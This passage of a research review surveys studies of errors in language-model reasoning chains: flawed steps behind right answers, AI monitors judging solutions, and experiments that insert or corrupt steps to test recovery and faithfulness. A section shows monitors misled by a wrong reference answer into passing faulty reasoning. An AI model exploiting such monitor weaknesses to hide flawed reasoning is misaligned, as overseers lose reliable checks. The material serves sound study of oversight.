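- Two broke the argument.

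One of the two argument-breaking errors is the false symmetry in the eigenvalue count described earlier. The other was in an answer to a question about what changes when a violinist fits a mute to the bridge, and whether the last quantity in a group goes up or down. That quantity was a resonance frequency, but the model answered "down" and gave the reason that an amplitude decreases. The frequency also goes down, because the mute adds mass, so the answer was right. Yeadon and colleagues had excluded multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder, but when part of an answer has only two options, a model still has a good chance of getting it right with bad reasoning.

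Two in 154 is 1.3%, but with so few cases, the true rate for such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. Yeadon and colleagues present the two cases only as illustrations.

### How well AI monitors find them

Yeadon and colleagues then asked eight language models, from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to the frontier model Fable 5, to act as monitors and report whether each solution contained an error and, if so, where the first one was. Without the reference answer, the monitors on average flagged 62% of the solutions that contained an error, but also 34.5% of those that did not. The monitors varied widely. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 94.5% of all solutions, while Fable 5 flagged 73% of those with an error and only 4% of those without.

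Finding the exact step was harder. The average monitor both flagged a flawed solution and named the right step only 26% of the time. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first error in solutions to science and logic problems, and found that current models also had difficulty locating it. In biology, physics and chemistry, GPT-5.5 located the first error in 31% to 41% of flawed solutions and accepted 65% to 75% of error-free ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better, locating the first error in 42% to 55% of flawed solutions and accepting 83% to 93% of error-free ones.

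Giving the monitors the reference answer, and telling them it was known to be correct, raised their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions they flag and the share of clean ones they pass) from 0.637 to 0.796. The gain in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, the share flagged fell by 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3. A monitor can tell that a solution with a wrong answer contains an error just by comparing its answer with the reference. A rule that made only this comparison would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888, higher than the average monitor, but would miss all 24 flawed solutions with right answers.

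To test whether the monitors were relying on this comparison, Yeadon and colleagues took 82 solutions with wrong answers and gave seven of the monitors each solution's own wrong answer as the reference. The share of solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true reference and 39 points lower than with no reference. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact faulty step without a reference. The monitors passed the solution in only 2 of these cases when given the true answer, but in 98 when given the false one. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions without a reference and only 19% with the false one.

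Conversely, showing the monitors a wrong reference answer for 50 clean solutions raised the share they flagged by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitors placed the error at a step in the middle of the solution, where the labels show none, rather than at the final answer.

Reference answers can also be wrong unintentionally. Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically unsound. A monitor that relies on such an answer may approve the faulty reasoning that leads to it and report nonexistent errors in reasoning that leads to a different answer.

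### What a penalty would hit

The average flagging rates give a rough idea of how the penalties would be distributed if a developer used these monitors, without reference answers, to penalise faulty reasoning in solutions that reach the right answer.

| Right-answer solutions | Number | Average share flagged | Expected number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 130 | 0.345 | 44.9 |
| Error repaired or in an abandoned attempt | 8 | 0.453 | 3.6 |
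| Error in a supplementary claim | 7 | 0.446 | 3.1 |
| Error absorbed by later steps | 7 | 0.571 | 4.0 |
| Argument-breaking error | 2 | 0.875 | 1.8 |
| Total | 154 | | about 57 |

About 57 of the 154 solutions would receive a penalty, but only about 12 of those would contain a real error, and fewer than 2 would have a broken argument. These figures are approximate because they average over eight very different monitors, the flagging rates for the error categories come from a handful of solutions each, and a flag counts even if it points to the wrong step. Gull and colleagues found a similar proportion of false alarms when they tested specialised step graders on engineering solutions. Even for their best grader, about three in four of the steps flagged in solutions with right answers were sound.

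A better monitor would solve only part of the problem. Fable 5 would wrongly flag about 5 of the 130 clean solutions instead of 45. But even a perfect monitor would penalise all 24 flawed solutions, and in 22 of them the error did not break the argument. To penalise only broken arguments, a monitor would also have to judge whether each error breaks the argument, which Yeadon and colleagues did not ask theirs to do.

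### Why these counts cannot show that an error is harmless

The errors in solutions that reach the right answer are mostly of kinds that rarely change it. Suppose models make two kinds of error equally often, and the first changes the answer 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Out of 100 solutions with each kind, 10 with the first and 90 with the second would still reach the right answer. This selection may partly explain the finding that 175 of 178 wrong steps were calculation errors, because a wrong formula is less likely than a rounding error to leave the answer unchanged.

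The physics study also includes solutions with wrong answers. Of its 107 solutions with an error, 24 (22%) reached the right answer. The simple formula for long chains sets this share to zero. One can't calculate the share from the figures of Zheng and colleagues, because they chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The 22% doesn't measure how much damage errors do, since a hard question can cause both an error and an unrelated failure.

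Some of the eight repaired or exploratory errors could also be errors that usually change the answer, because the model might have failed to correct or abandon them in most other attempts.

Labels that stop at the first false step can also miss the error responsible for the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) instead traces which steps of a chain serve as premises for the final answer. In the long chains of reasoning models, most erroneous steps were not used in this way. A manual check of these errors found that 90% really were unused, for example because the model had backtracked, while the other 10% only appeared unused because links were missing from the annotation. Among models that write shorter solutions, fewer errors went unused on competition mathematics problems than on multiple-choice science questions, where a model can get an intermediate result wrong and still pick the right option.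 However, these links describe the written argument, which the model may not have followed when it produced its answer.

In the pilot of the physics study, annotators disagreed most about how to treat abandoned attempts. Language models have trouble with these attempts too. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that a strong model, given whole reasoning chains that had ended in wrong answers, often attributed the error to an abandoned branch instead of the derivation that led to the answer.

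The count depends on the labelling rule. In the physics study, 15.6% of right answers had an error in their reasoning. Excluding the eight repaired or exploratory cases lowers that share to 10.4%, and also excluding the supplementary claims lowers it to 5.8%.

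## Inserting an error and letting the model continue

Annotators can find the errors in a solution that reached the right answer, but they cannot see how often the same errors would have led to a wrong one. Researchers can estimate this by putting errors into chains themselves. The usual experiment runs as follows:

1. The model solves a problem, and the researchers keep its chain if the answer is right.
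2. They corrupt one step, for instance by changing a number.
3. They delete everything after that step.
4. The model writes the rest of the chain and a new answer.
5. The researchers check whether the new answer is still right.

In the pens example, researchers would change 36 pens to 24, delete the later lines containing the 72-dollar bill and the answer "yes", and let the model continue. If the model then writes a bill of 48 dollars and answers "no", the error has propagated. Without the deletion, the model could copy the correct bill.

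The experiment estimates *Q(s, c)* − *Q(s, e)*, where *c* is the model's own correct step and *e* is the inserted error. This has the same form as the gain from correction, but here the error comes from outside the model, and the model can solve the question.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this experiment, using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to find the share of all the people who own at least four, which is 7.2%. A second model changed the 24% to 20% in the first model's reasoning. The first model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The nearest option was 7.2%, so choosing it would have given the right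 answer despite the error.

Lanham and colleagues also used chains with wrong answers, and they counted how often the answer changed, not how often it became wrong. Averaged over the position of the mistake, their score for changed answers was 0.52 on algebra problems, where the model was right 43% of the time, and 0.07 on easy science questions, where it was right 96% of the time. Some of this difference could be noise, because a model that is unsure of its answer will also change it more often when it rewrites the rest of the chain with no mistake inserted.

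### More propagation on harder tasks

Jia and Mu ran a much larger experiment and kept only chains with right answers. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model from 2024. On GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems, they either changed a number or swapped an operator. They also used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. There they inserted five kinds of misleading sentence, which

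- asserted a wrong answer with confidence,
- ruled out the right answer,
- reversed a conclusion,
- drew a false analogy, or
- denied a factual premise.

They placed each corruption a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain and got 21,238 continuations with usable labels. In a *bypass*, the model continues as if the error were not there. In a *self-correction*, it identifies the error and fixes it. In a *propagation*, it uses the error and reaches a wrong answer. Their "bypass" also covers absorbed errors, where the model uses the false step but still reaches the right answer.

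| Task | Accuracy without an inserted error | Bypass | Self-correction | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Propagation rises as accuracy falls, but the tasks also received different kinds of error. Jia and Mu therefore inserted misleading sentences into GSM8K chains, and changed numbers and operators in one of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, multistep arithmetic. The propagation rates were:

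| Inserted error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading sentence | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of error. In a statistical model of all their results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%. But the kind of error made a large difference in the right-hand column, where a changed number did over three times as much damage as a misleading sentence. Pooling the results partly cancels this effect, because changed numbers did slightly less damage than sentences on two other tasks, counting objects and evaluating logical expressions. Jia and Mu explain that a changed number corrupts the work only if the task is itself arithmetic. The most damaging errors were those that fed directly into a calculation the model found hard.

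Comparisons within MMLU avoid this problem, because all its subjects have the same format and received the same kinds of error. Propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. The model was right 93% of the time in high-school psychology, but only 36% in college mathematics, where propagation was 52.2%.

On multistep arithmetic, the size of a numerical error hardly mattered. The error propagated in 68.1% of cases when 1 was added to a number and in 66.4% when the number was doubled. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, however, found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B all recovered more often when a number in a word problem was too high by 101 than when it was too high by 1. Adding 101 to a small number often makes it absurd, whereas doubling it usually does not.

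Early errors propagated to the answer more often than late ones. The rate fell from 33.5% for errors a quarter of the way through the chain to 27.4% at the midpoint and 22.5% at three quarters. It was 19.7% when the original chain had one or two steps left and 41.0% when it had nine or more. Under the simple repair model described earlier, early errors should propagate less often, because the language model has the same chance of fixing an error at every later step. In these chains, the extra steps seem to have given the language model more chances to build on the error. But part of the pattern may come from the mix of tasks. Among chains with three or four steps left, errors at the midpoint propagated less often than both earlier and later ones.

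Jia and Mu repeated the experiment with two other models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was less accurate than Gemma and followed errors more often, in 12.4% of cases on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to reproduce the long reasoning of the larger R1, followed errors in only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% of cases. Jia and Mu attribute this to self-checking learned in training. But they corrupted the numbered steps that this model writes after its long reasoning. If that reasoning was still in the model's context, as it is in normal use, the model could have copied the right answer from it.

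### How reliable the labels are

The final answer alone shows whether an error propagated, but distinguishing bypass from self-correction takes judgement. Jia and Mu gave this task to a language model and tested four versions of its instructions. Among continuations that reached the right answer, the share labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across the four versions. The versions differed, for example, in how they treated a continuation that uses the right value without mentioning the wrong one.

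Two people then labelled 500 of the continuations. They agreed with each other on every case of propagation, but found much less self-correction than the published labels show. Of 119 continuations with a published label of self-correction, they classed 86 as bypass. In many of these, the inserted sentence had named the correct option, or an option that did not exist, so the model had little to correct. The 36.3% self-correction rate on MMLU is therefore probably much too high.

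The annotators also lowered the propagation rate on BIG-Bench Hard, from 11 of 25 randomly sampled continuations in the published labels to 6 (24%). On MMLU the count fell from 5 of 27 to 4 (15%). These samples are too small to show that the rates on the two benchmarks differ. Most of the labelling mistakes arose because the program that extracted the answers had picked up a stray letter "A". The annotators found no such mistakes on MMLU, and the multistep arithmetic results are unaffected because their answers are whole numbers. The case for an effect of difficulty therefore rests mainly on the MMLU and arithmetic comparisons.

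Jia and Mu also tried to predict the outcome from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input. The best probe for bypass was right 79.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points better than always guessing the most common outcome. Against a human annotator's labels, however, it was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for always guessing "bypass". Much of what a probe learns can depend on the labels. An earlier three-way probe reached 99.9% accuracy with labels from a keyword rule, but those labels partly reflected the kind of error inserted. Its accuracy fell to 75.0% when Jia and Mu replaced them with labels from the language model.

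Jia and Mu then tried to change the outcome by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the activations while the model writes. They tried various strengths of the pattern that the probe associated with propagation, but it had no more effect than random patterns. Combining eight patterns at the highest strength changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases of propagation. The activations thus contain some information about whether the model will follow an error, but Jia and Mu could not reliably use it to prevent this.

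### Reasoning models that usually recover

Recovery is far more common in von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They tested nine open reasoning models, which have training in writing long chains before they answer, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The problems came from mathematical olympiads, science and logic, and the researchers kept only those that all nine models had solved. They interrupted each chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and made one of seven changes:

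- a correct next step by another model;
- a paraphrase of the whole chain so far;
- random characters scattered through the latest step;
- a paragraph from Wikipedia;
- a wrong next step;
- an invented mathematical fact;
- the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic.

Only the wrong step and the invented fact are meant to insert an error about the problem. Each model wrote eight continuations for each change at each point, about 2.9 million chains in all. Von Recum and colleagues counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight reached the right answer. By this standard, most models were almost perfectly robust to most changes. The smallest model did worst, and early changes did more harm than late ones.

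A majority standard can hide a large drop in accuracy, since a model that falls from eight right answers to five still passes. Von Recum and colleagues also report plain accuracy for one test. They inserted up to five wrong steps into reasoning chains for logic problems, starting 30% of the way through the chain, and let the model write a paragraph between insertions.

| Model | After one wrong step | After five wrong steps |
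|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 84.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 94.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% |

Some of the smallest model's failures may not be due to the inserted errors. Von Recum and colleagues selected problems that each model had solved once, but a model that solves a problem once may fail on another attempt. Inserting a correct step from another model also reduced accuracy about as much as inserting a wrong one, which suggests that some of the failures had other causes.

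However, some of the steps inserted as errors may have been correct. In von Recum and colleagues' example problem, writing a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. Their example of a wrong step repeats this condition and adds that the new number is 500 plus the original. Both statements are true, so a model can accept the step and still reach the right answer. If many of the inserted steps were like this one, the recovery rates are too high.

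Recovery also made the chains longer. In eight of the nine models, an inserted wrong step lengthened the chain by 9% to 32%, and an invented fact by 11% to 66%. A Wikipedia paragraph, which is easier to recognise as out of place, lengthened it by 53% to 665%. The ninth model, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote about five times as much after a wrong step. But it did the same after a correct step from another model, so fixing the error does not explain the extra text.

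### Expressions of doubt

Reasoning models often react to an inserted sentence with a phrase such as "Wait, no". Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to classify the 20 sentences after each change. In unaltered reasoning chains, it classed about 15% of sentences as expressing doubt about the earlier reasoning. That share rose sharply after most changes, especially unrelated text and errors, and returned to its usual level within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in chains that went on to reach the right answer.

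This quick return to normal may help explain why early errors do more harm. If a model mostly corrects an error within a few sentences or not at all, an early error that survives those sentences is unlikely to be corrected later, and the model has many steps left in which to build on it.

Paraphrasing, by contrast, made the models express less doubt. The paraphrases kept the content of the reasoning but removed many of its hesitations, leaving doubt in only about 7% of sentences. The models then continued in the same confident style, with doubt in about 8% of sentences. Seven of the nine models wrote chains that were 22% to 62% shorter. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including inserting errors.

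Von Recum and colleagues take this as evidence that doubt helps models to recover. The comparison is imperfect because paraphrasing altered every step so far, while most other changes altered only one. Some paraphrases also lost content. In a check of 100 mathematical chains, a language model judged 7 paraphrases not equivalent to the original. Adding the word "Wait" after the change tests the effect of doubt more directly. On the logic problems, this raised robustness by 7 to 21 percentage points after an unrelated opening, depending on its position, but by less than one point after a wrong step. Robustness after a wrong step was already near the maximum, so the test could hardly have shown a large benefit.

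The same word does much more for models without reasoning training. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and tested 14 open models. They reliably corrected the user's errors but often continued from their own. Tsui calls the relative loss of accuracy the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

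If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's, but 28% of the time when the error seems to be its own, its blind spot is 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the 14 models, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. Many of these models could therefore have corrected the errors but did not start to on their own.

Tsui traces this blind spot to training data. In several collections of example answers for ordinary models, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 such words. Fine-tuning on only 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%.

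### Errors in the opening steps

Several studies place the error near the beginning, where it does the most harm. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, let a model write about the first 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a solution. A separate model, Llama 3.1 405B, then corrupted this opening, for example by moving a decimal point or by changing "60% of" to "60% more than". The first model continued in the same reply, without a request to check its work. In a second version, all the models continued from openings that another model had written. The accuracies on GSM8K for four of the seven models were:

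| Model | No inserted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

Silver and colleagues emphasise that even models without reasoning training correct some errors unprompted. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, solved 43% of the problems despite the inserted errors. But only R1, DeepSeek's large reasoning model from 2025, came close to its normal accuracy.

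In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) report similar losses. They gave 13 models, including some released in late 2025, the first few steps of a GSM8K solution containing a false calculation such as 9 × 4 = 15. Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy, and larger models lost much less. Adding irrelevant remarks to the solution lowered accuracy by at most 6%. Converting a quantity to another unit, for example from minutes to seconds, lowered medium-sized models' accuracy by more than 5%, although the converted steps were true. An edit can therefore lower accuracy without introducing an error, so experiments need true but unusual edits for comparison.

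Liao, Chen and colleagues, in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied the first step of long chains of reasoning on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. They stopped R1-Distill-Qwen-7B after its first step and made it answer at once. The full chain was right 79.7% of the time when this early answer was right, and 39.7% of the time when the early answer was wrong. An early answer could be wrong without any error in the first step, because that step may not have got far enough.

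Liao and colleagues' second experiment tests cause and effect more directly. They took the final summary of a correct solution, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and used the rest as the first step of a new chain. In one version they left the result unchanged wherever it still appeared, and in the other they changed it by 1 or 10. The model then continued after the word "Alternatively".

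| Model | Accuracy with the right result | Accuracy with the wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 100% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 100% | 78.7% |

The wrong version is an unusual first step because it gives an almost complete solution with a false result. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether a model will reject a convincing wrong answer than of how it handles a small error in its opening line.

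Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted an entire wrong chain of thought from a weaker model at the start of R1-Distill models' reasoning. Accuracy dropped severely. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped a lot, but the models still did much worse than when they started from scratch.

### Why the recovery rates differ so much

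Three of these studies used R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so a difference between models cannot explain why its results vary so widely.

| Study | Questions | Inserted text | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Mu | GSM8K problems it had solved | One corrupted step, after its long reasoning | 94.9% |
| Jia and Mu | BIG-Bench Hard problems it had solved | One corrupted step, after its long reasoning | 83.2% |
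| Von Recum and colleagues | Logic problems that nine models had solved | One wrong step, 30% of the way through | 94.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | AIME problems | A near-complete solution with a wrong result | 28.5% |

The model recovers from a single wrong sentence on a problem it can solve, but usually not from a long, coherent but wrong argument on a problem near the limit of its ability. The table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the problems and how much from the inserted text, because Liao and colleagues changed both.

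Differences in the models' training and capability explain much of why Jia and Mu found high propagation rates while von Recum and colleagues found high recovery rates. Both studies used tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, including one on logical fallacies and one on judging causes. In Jia and Mu's tests, Gemma-2-9B-IT followed the error 87.1% of the time on the fallacies and 72.3% on the causes, although the faulty extraction of answers may have inflated both figures. In von Recum and colleagues' tests, all but the smallest of the reasoning models got at least 94% of the logic problems right after one wrong step.

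Von Recum and colleagues also had models continue each other's chains after a change. QwQ-32B was robust on 97% to 99% of problems, whichever model had started the chain. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was robust on only 65% to 67%, even when QwQ-32B had started the chain. Recovery therefore depended far more on the model that continued the chain than on the one that started it.

The choice of problems widens the gap. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could solve, so most of the problems were easy for the larger models. Jia and Mu required only that the model being tested had solved the problem, so their set included many problems that the model could barely solve.

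These differences don't explain the conflicting results on GSM8K. Gemma 2 27B solved only 12.1% of the problems in the experiment by Silver and colleagues, while a smaller Gemma 2 model followed just 3.9% of the errors that Jia and Mu inserted. Difficulty probably doesn't account for this, since both models normally solve most of the problems. One possible reason is that many of Jia and Mu's edits were harmless in themselves. If a swapped operator turns 5 + 3 = 8 into 5 − 3 = 8, the model can go on using the 8 without correcting anything. Consistent with this, errors propagated in 2.6% of cases when an operator was swapped and in 8.6% when a number was changed. Yee and colleagues avoided the problem by checking by hand that each inserted error would change the answer if the model carried it forward.

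Inserted errors also do not always do more harm on harder problems. In the experiment by Silver and colleagues, Gemma 2 27B kept 13% of its normal accuracy on GSM8K but 44% on MATH-500, a harder set of competition problems. An opening of 100 tokens is a smaller share of a long competition solution than of a short school one, so the model may have had less to correct and more of the solution left to work out.

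### Inserted errors and the model's own

An inserted error usually follows correct steps on a problem the model can solve, and the false sentence is often one the model would hardly ever write. This may make the error easy to spot, as Silver and colleagues warn about their own experiment. When a model makes an error by itself, it has assigned that step a high probability, and it may make the same mistake again when it checks. The misreading that caused the error may also affect later steps.

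Yee and colleagues tested one part of this difference. GPT-4 recovered most often from errors in copying a number that appeared correctly earlier in the text, less often from a wrong calculation result, and least often when the same wrong result appeared twice. After a single inserted error, the text still contains the right value or the means of finding it. A model may have repeated its own error several times before anyone looks for it.

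Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, compared inserted errors with the models' own. They began the reasoning of R1-Distill models with an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6. In 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems, the reasoning ended with a wrong result but the model then gave the right answer, a recovery that the text of the reasoning does not show. Without an inserted error, this happened in at most 1.9% of all problems, but that figure exaggerates the contrast because the reasoning was seldom wrong. When it was wrong, the models still gave the right answer about 7% to 11% of the time. The models' own errors fell on problems that were harder for them, which must account for some of the remaining gap.

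Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the same models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The blind spot therefore explains only part of the failure to correct natural errors. In the other cases, the models may have lacked the knowledge to make the correction.

Errors can also be harder to recover from when they come in text the model didn't write. QwQ 32B Preview solved 66.4% of GSM8K problems after an error in its own opening, but only 24.0% after an error in another model's opening. Silver and colleagues found that the model often failed to start its usual self-checking after text in an unfamiliar style. Experiments with inserted errors therefore may not always underestimate the harm of a model's own errors.

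For some uses, the errors that matter come from outside the model. Jia and Mu mention wrong results from software tools, false statements in retrieved documents and faulty reasoning passed on by another AI agent. To measure the harm from a model's own errors, researchers need on-policy edits, which use steps sampled from that model.

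## Editing a finished chain and asking for the answer

When a model continues from an inserted error, it rewrites everything after the error. Researchers can instead edit a chain, keep the text that follows the edit, and ask the model only for an answer. This takes much less compute because the model writes only a few words, but it doesn't measure the same thing.

If researchers change 36 pens to 24 in the pens example but keep the later lines, the chain still contains the bill of 72 dollars, and the model can repeat the original "yes". The count can then look unimportant even if the model needed it to write the next line. The test shows how a model uses a finished chain, which may differ from how it produced the chain.

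Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call this kind of effect "local" because it concerns one specific chain rather than all the chains the model might have written. They remove parts of a finished chain and measure how the probability of each later part changes, without generating new text.

### The closing answer line

Many worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 72". In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested how much this line affects the results. Garcia divided solutions to GSM8K problems into thirds and corrupted one third at a time, for instance by adding 1 to its numbers or swapping its operators. Qwen 2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, then read each solution and gave an answer. Garcia repeated the test on solutions without the answer line.

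| Corrupted part | Right answers, chains with the answer line | Right answers, chains without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Last third | 21.0% | 92.0% |

Corrupting the last third of the chain lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points when the chain included the answer line, and by 4 points when it didn't. The last third had seemed crucial mainly because it contained the answer.

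An invented chain shows how this can mislead. The school now wants the exact bill:

1. There are 3 boxes of 12 pens.
2. 3 × 12 = 36 pens.
3. Each pen costs 2 dollars.
4. 36 × 2 = 72 dollars.
5. To check, 72 ÷ 2 = 36.
6. The answer is 72.

Adding 1 to every number in the last third of the chain gives "To check, 73 ÷ 3 = 37. The answer is 73." A model that copies the last line now answers 73, and a researcher might conclude that the error in the check changed the answer. But if the researcher deletes line 6 and corrupts only the check, the model can still take 72 from line 4. A researcher can just as easily make the opposite mistake. Changing 36 to 24 in line 2 leaves "The answer is 72" in place, so a serious miscount looks harmless when the model copies the last line.

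Garcia also varied the steps and the answer line separately:

| Steps | Answer line | Right answers, Qwen 2.5-3B | Right answers, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 98.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

Garcia's conclusion that the steps matter far less than the answer line holds only when that line is correct. In that case, wrong steps lower accuracy by at most 5 points. When the answer line is wrong, correct steps raise accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger. The models do use the steps, but a correct answer line hides most of their effect.

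### Right steps with a wrong last line

Pairing correct steps with a wrong answer line also directly tests what a model relies on. Garcia ran this test on models of several sizes.

| Model | Right answers when the line is right | Answers that follow a wrong line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 97% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 73% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 30% |
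| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 96% | 1% |

The 100% figure for Qwen 2.5-7B ignores minus signs, which the model often put in front of its answers for no reason. If only exact matches count, it followed the wrong answer line 30% of the time, but it never gave the right answer, whether or not signs were counted. Without any answer line, it gave the right number for 99% of the problems, again ignoring signs, so it could read the steps.

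The table somewhat exaggerates the effect of size, because the Qwen 2.5-7B test used a more forceful closing line than the 32B test. With the same version of the test, Qwen 2.5 models followed the wrong line 59% of the time at 7B, 6% at 14B and 1% at 32B. The decline is still large. Garcia tested no model above 32B, so these results don't show that frontier models make this mistake.

The position of the wrong answer also affects whether a model follows it. When Garcia moved it from the last line to a heading above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time. Even when Qwen 2.5-3B had written the steps itself, it followed a wrong last line in 69% of cases.

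A step that has no effect on a model reading the finished chain may still have been necessary while the chain was being written. Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B partway through its own chains and asked for an answer. The model was right on 2% of problems after the first step, 14% after the second and 56% after the whole chain.

### Three controls

Garcia proposes three controls for experiments that corrupt chains:

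- *Question-only accuracy.* Researchers should check that the model does clearly better with the chain than without it. If it can answer from the question alone, it may ignore any corruption.
- *Chain format.* They should report where the chain states its answer, and repeat the test without that statement.
- *All positions.* They should corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, since a test of one position cannot separate the effect of a step from the effect of the answer text.

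The edit in the second control can have side effects. When Garcia replaced the answer line with a promise to verify the computation, Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. A more neutral sentence avoided most of this, but accuracy on unaltered steps still fell from 61% to 27%. Among the 76 problems that the model solved both with and without the line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 97 points with the line and 11 without it.

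Garcia presents the experiment on Qwen 2.5-3B as a re-analysis of Lanham and colleagues' method. But Lanham and colleagues' model rewrote everything after an inserted mistake, so it had no old answer line to copy. The confound applies to experiments that keep the later text. It may also matter less when a model can reason again before it answers. In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B lost no accuracy on chains with the answer line, whichever third of the chain Garcia corrupted.

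### "True" and "decorative" steps

Even without an answer line, changing a single step can give a misleading result if an earlier step already provides the same information. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, try to account for this by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed.

They cut the chain off just after the step, add "The final result is", and measure the model's confidence in the answer it gave after its full chain. Let *C* be the earlier steps and *s* the step to be tested, and let *C′* and *s′* be versions with small changes to their numbers, of 1 to 3 in either direction. If a step contains no numbers, they delete it instead. With *P* as the model's confidence in its original answer, the two effects are

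necessity = *P*(*C*, *s*) − *P*(*C*, *s′*),

sufficiency = *P*(*C′*, *s*) − *P*(*C′*, *s′*),

and the True-Thinking Score is the average of their sizes:

score = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|).

With the earlier lines of the pens chain intact, changing the check in line 5 might lower the model's confidence in 72 only from 0.98 to 0.97. With the earlier lines corrupted, the model's confidence might be 0.70 with a correct check and 0.10 with a corrupted one. The check's score would be ½ (0.01 + 0.60) = 0.305, although the first test alone suggests that the check has almost no effect.

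Zhao and colleagues call steps that affect the answer "true thinking" and steps with minimal effect "decorative". On the MATH competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored at most 0.005, as did about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. The scores were very uneven. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME problems, the mean was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Low-scoring steps included many calculations and some self-checks. In Zhao and colleagues' post on an earlier version of the work, about 12% of one model's self-checking steps and 21% of another's scored below 0.005.

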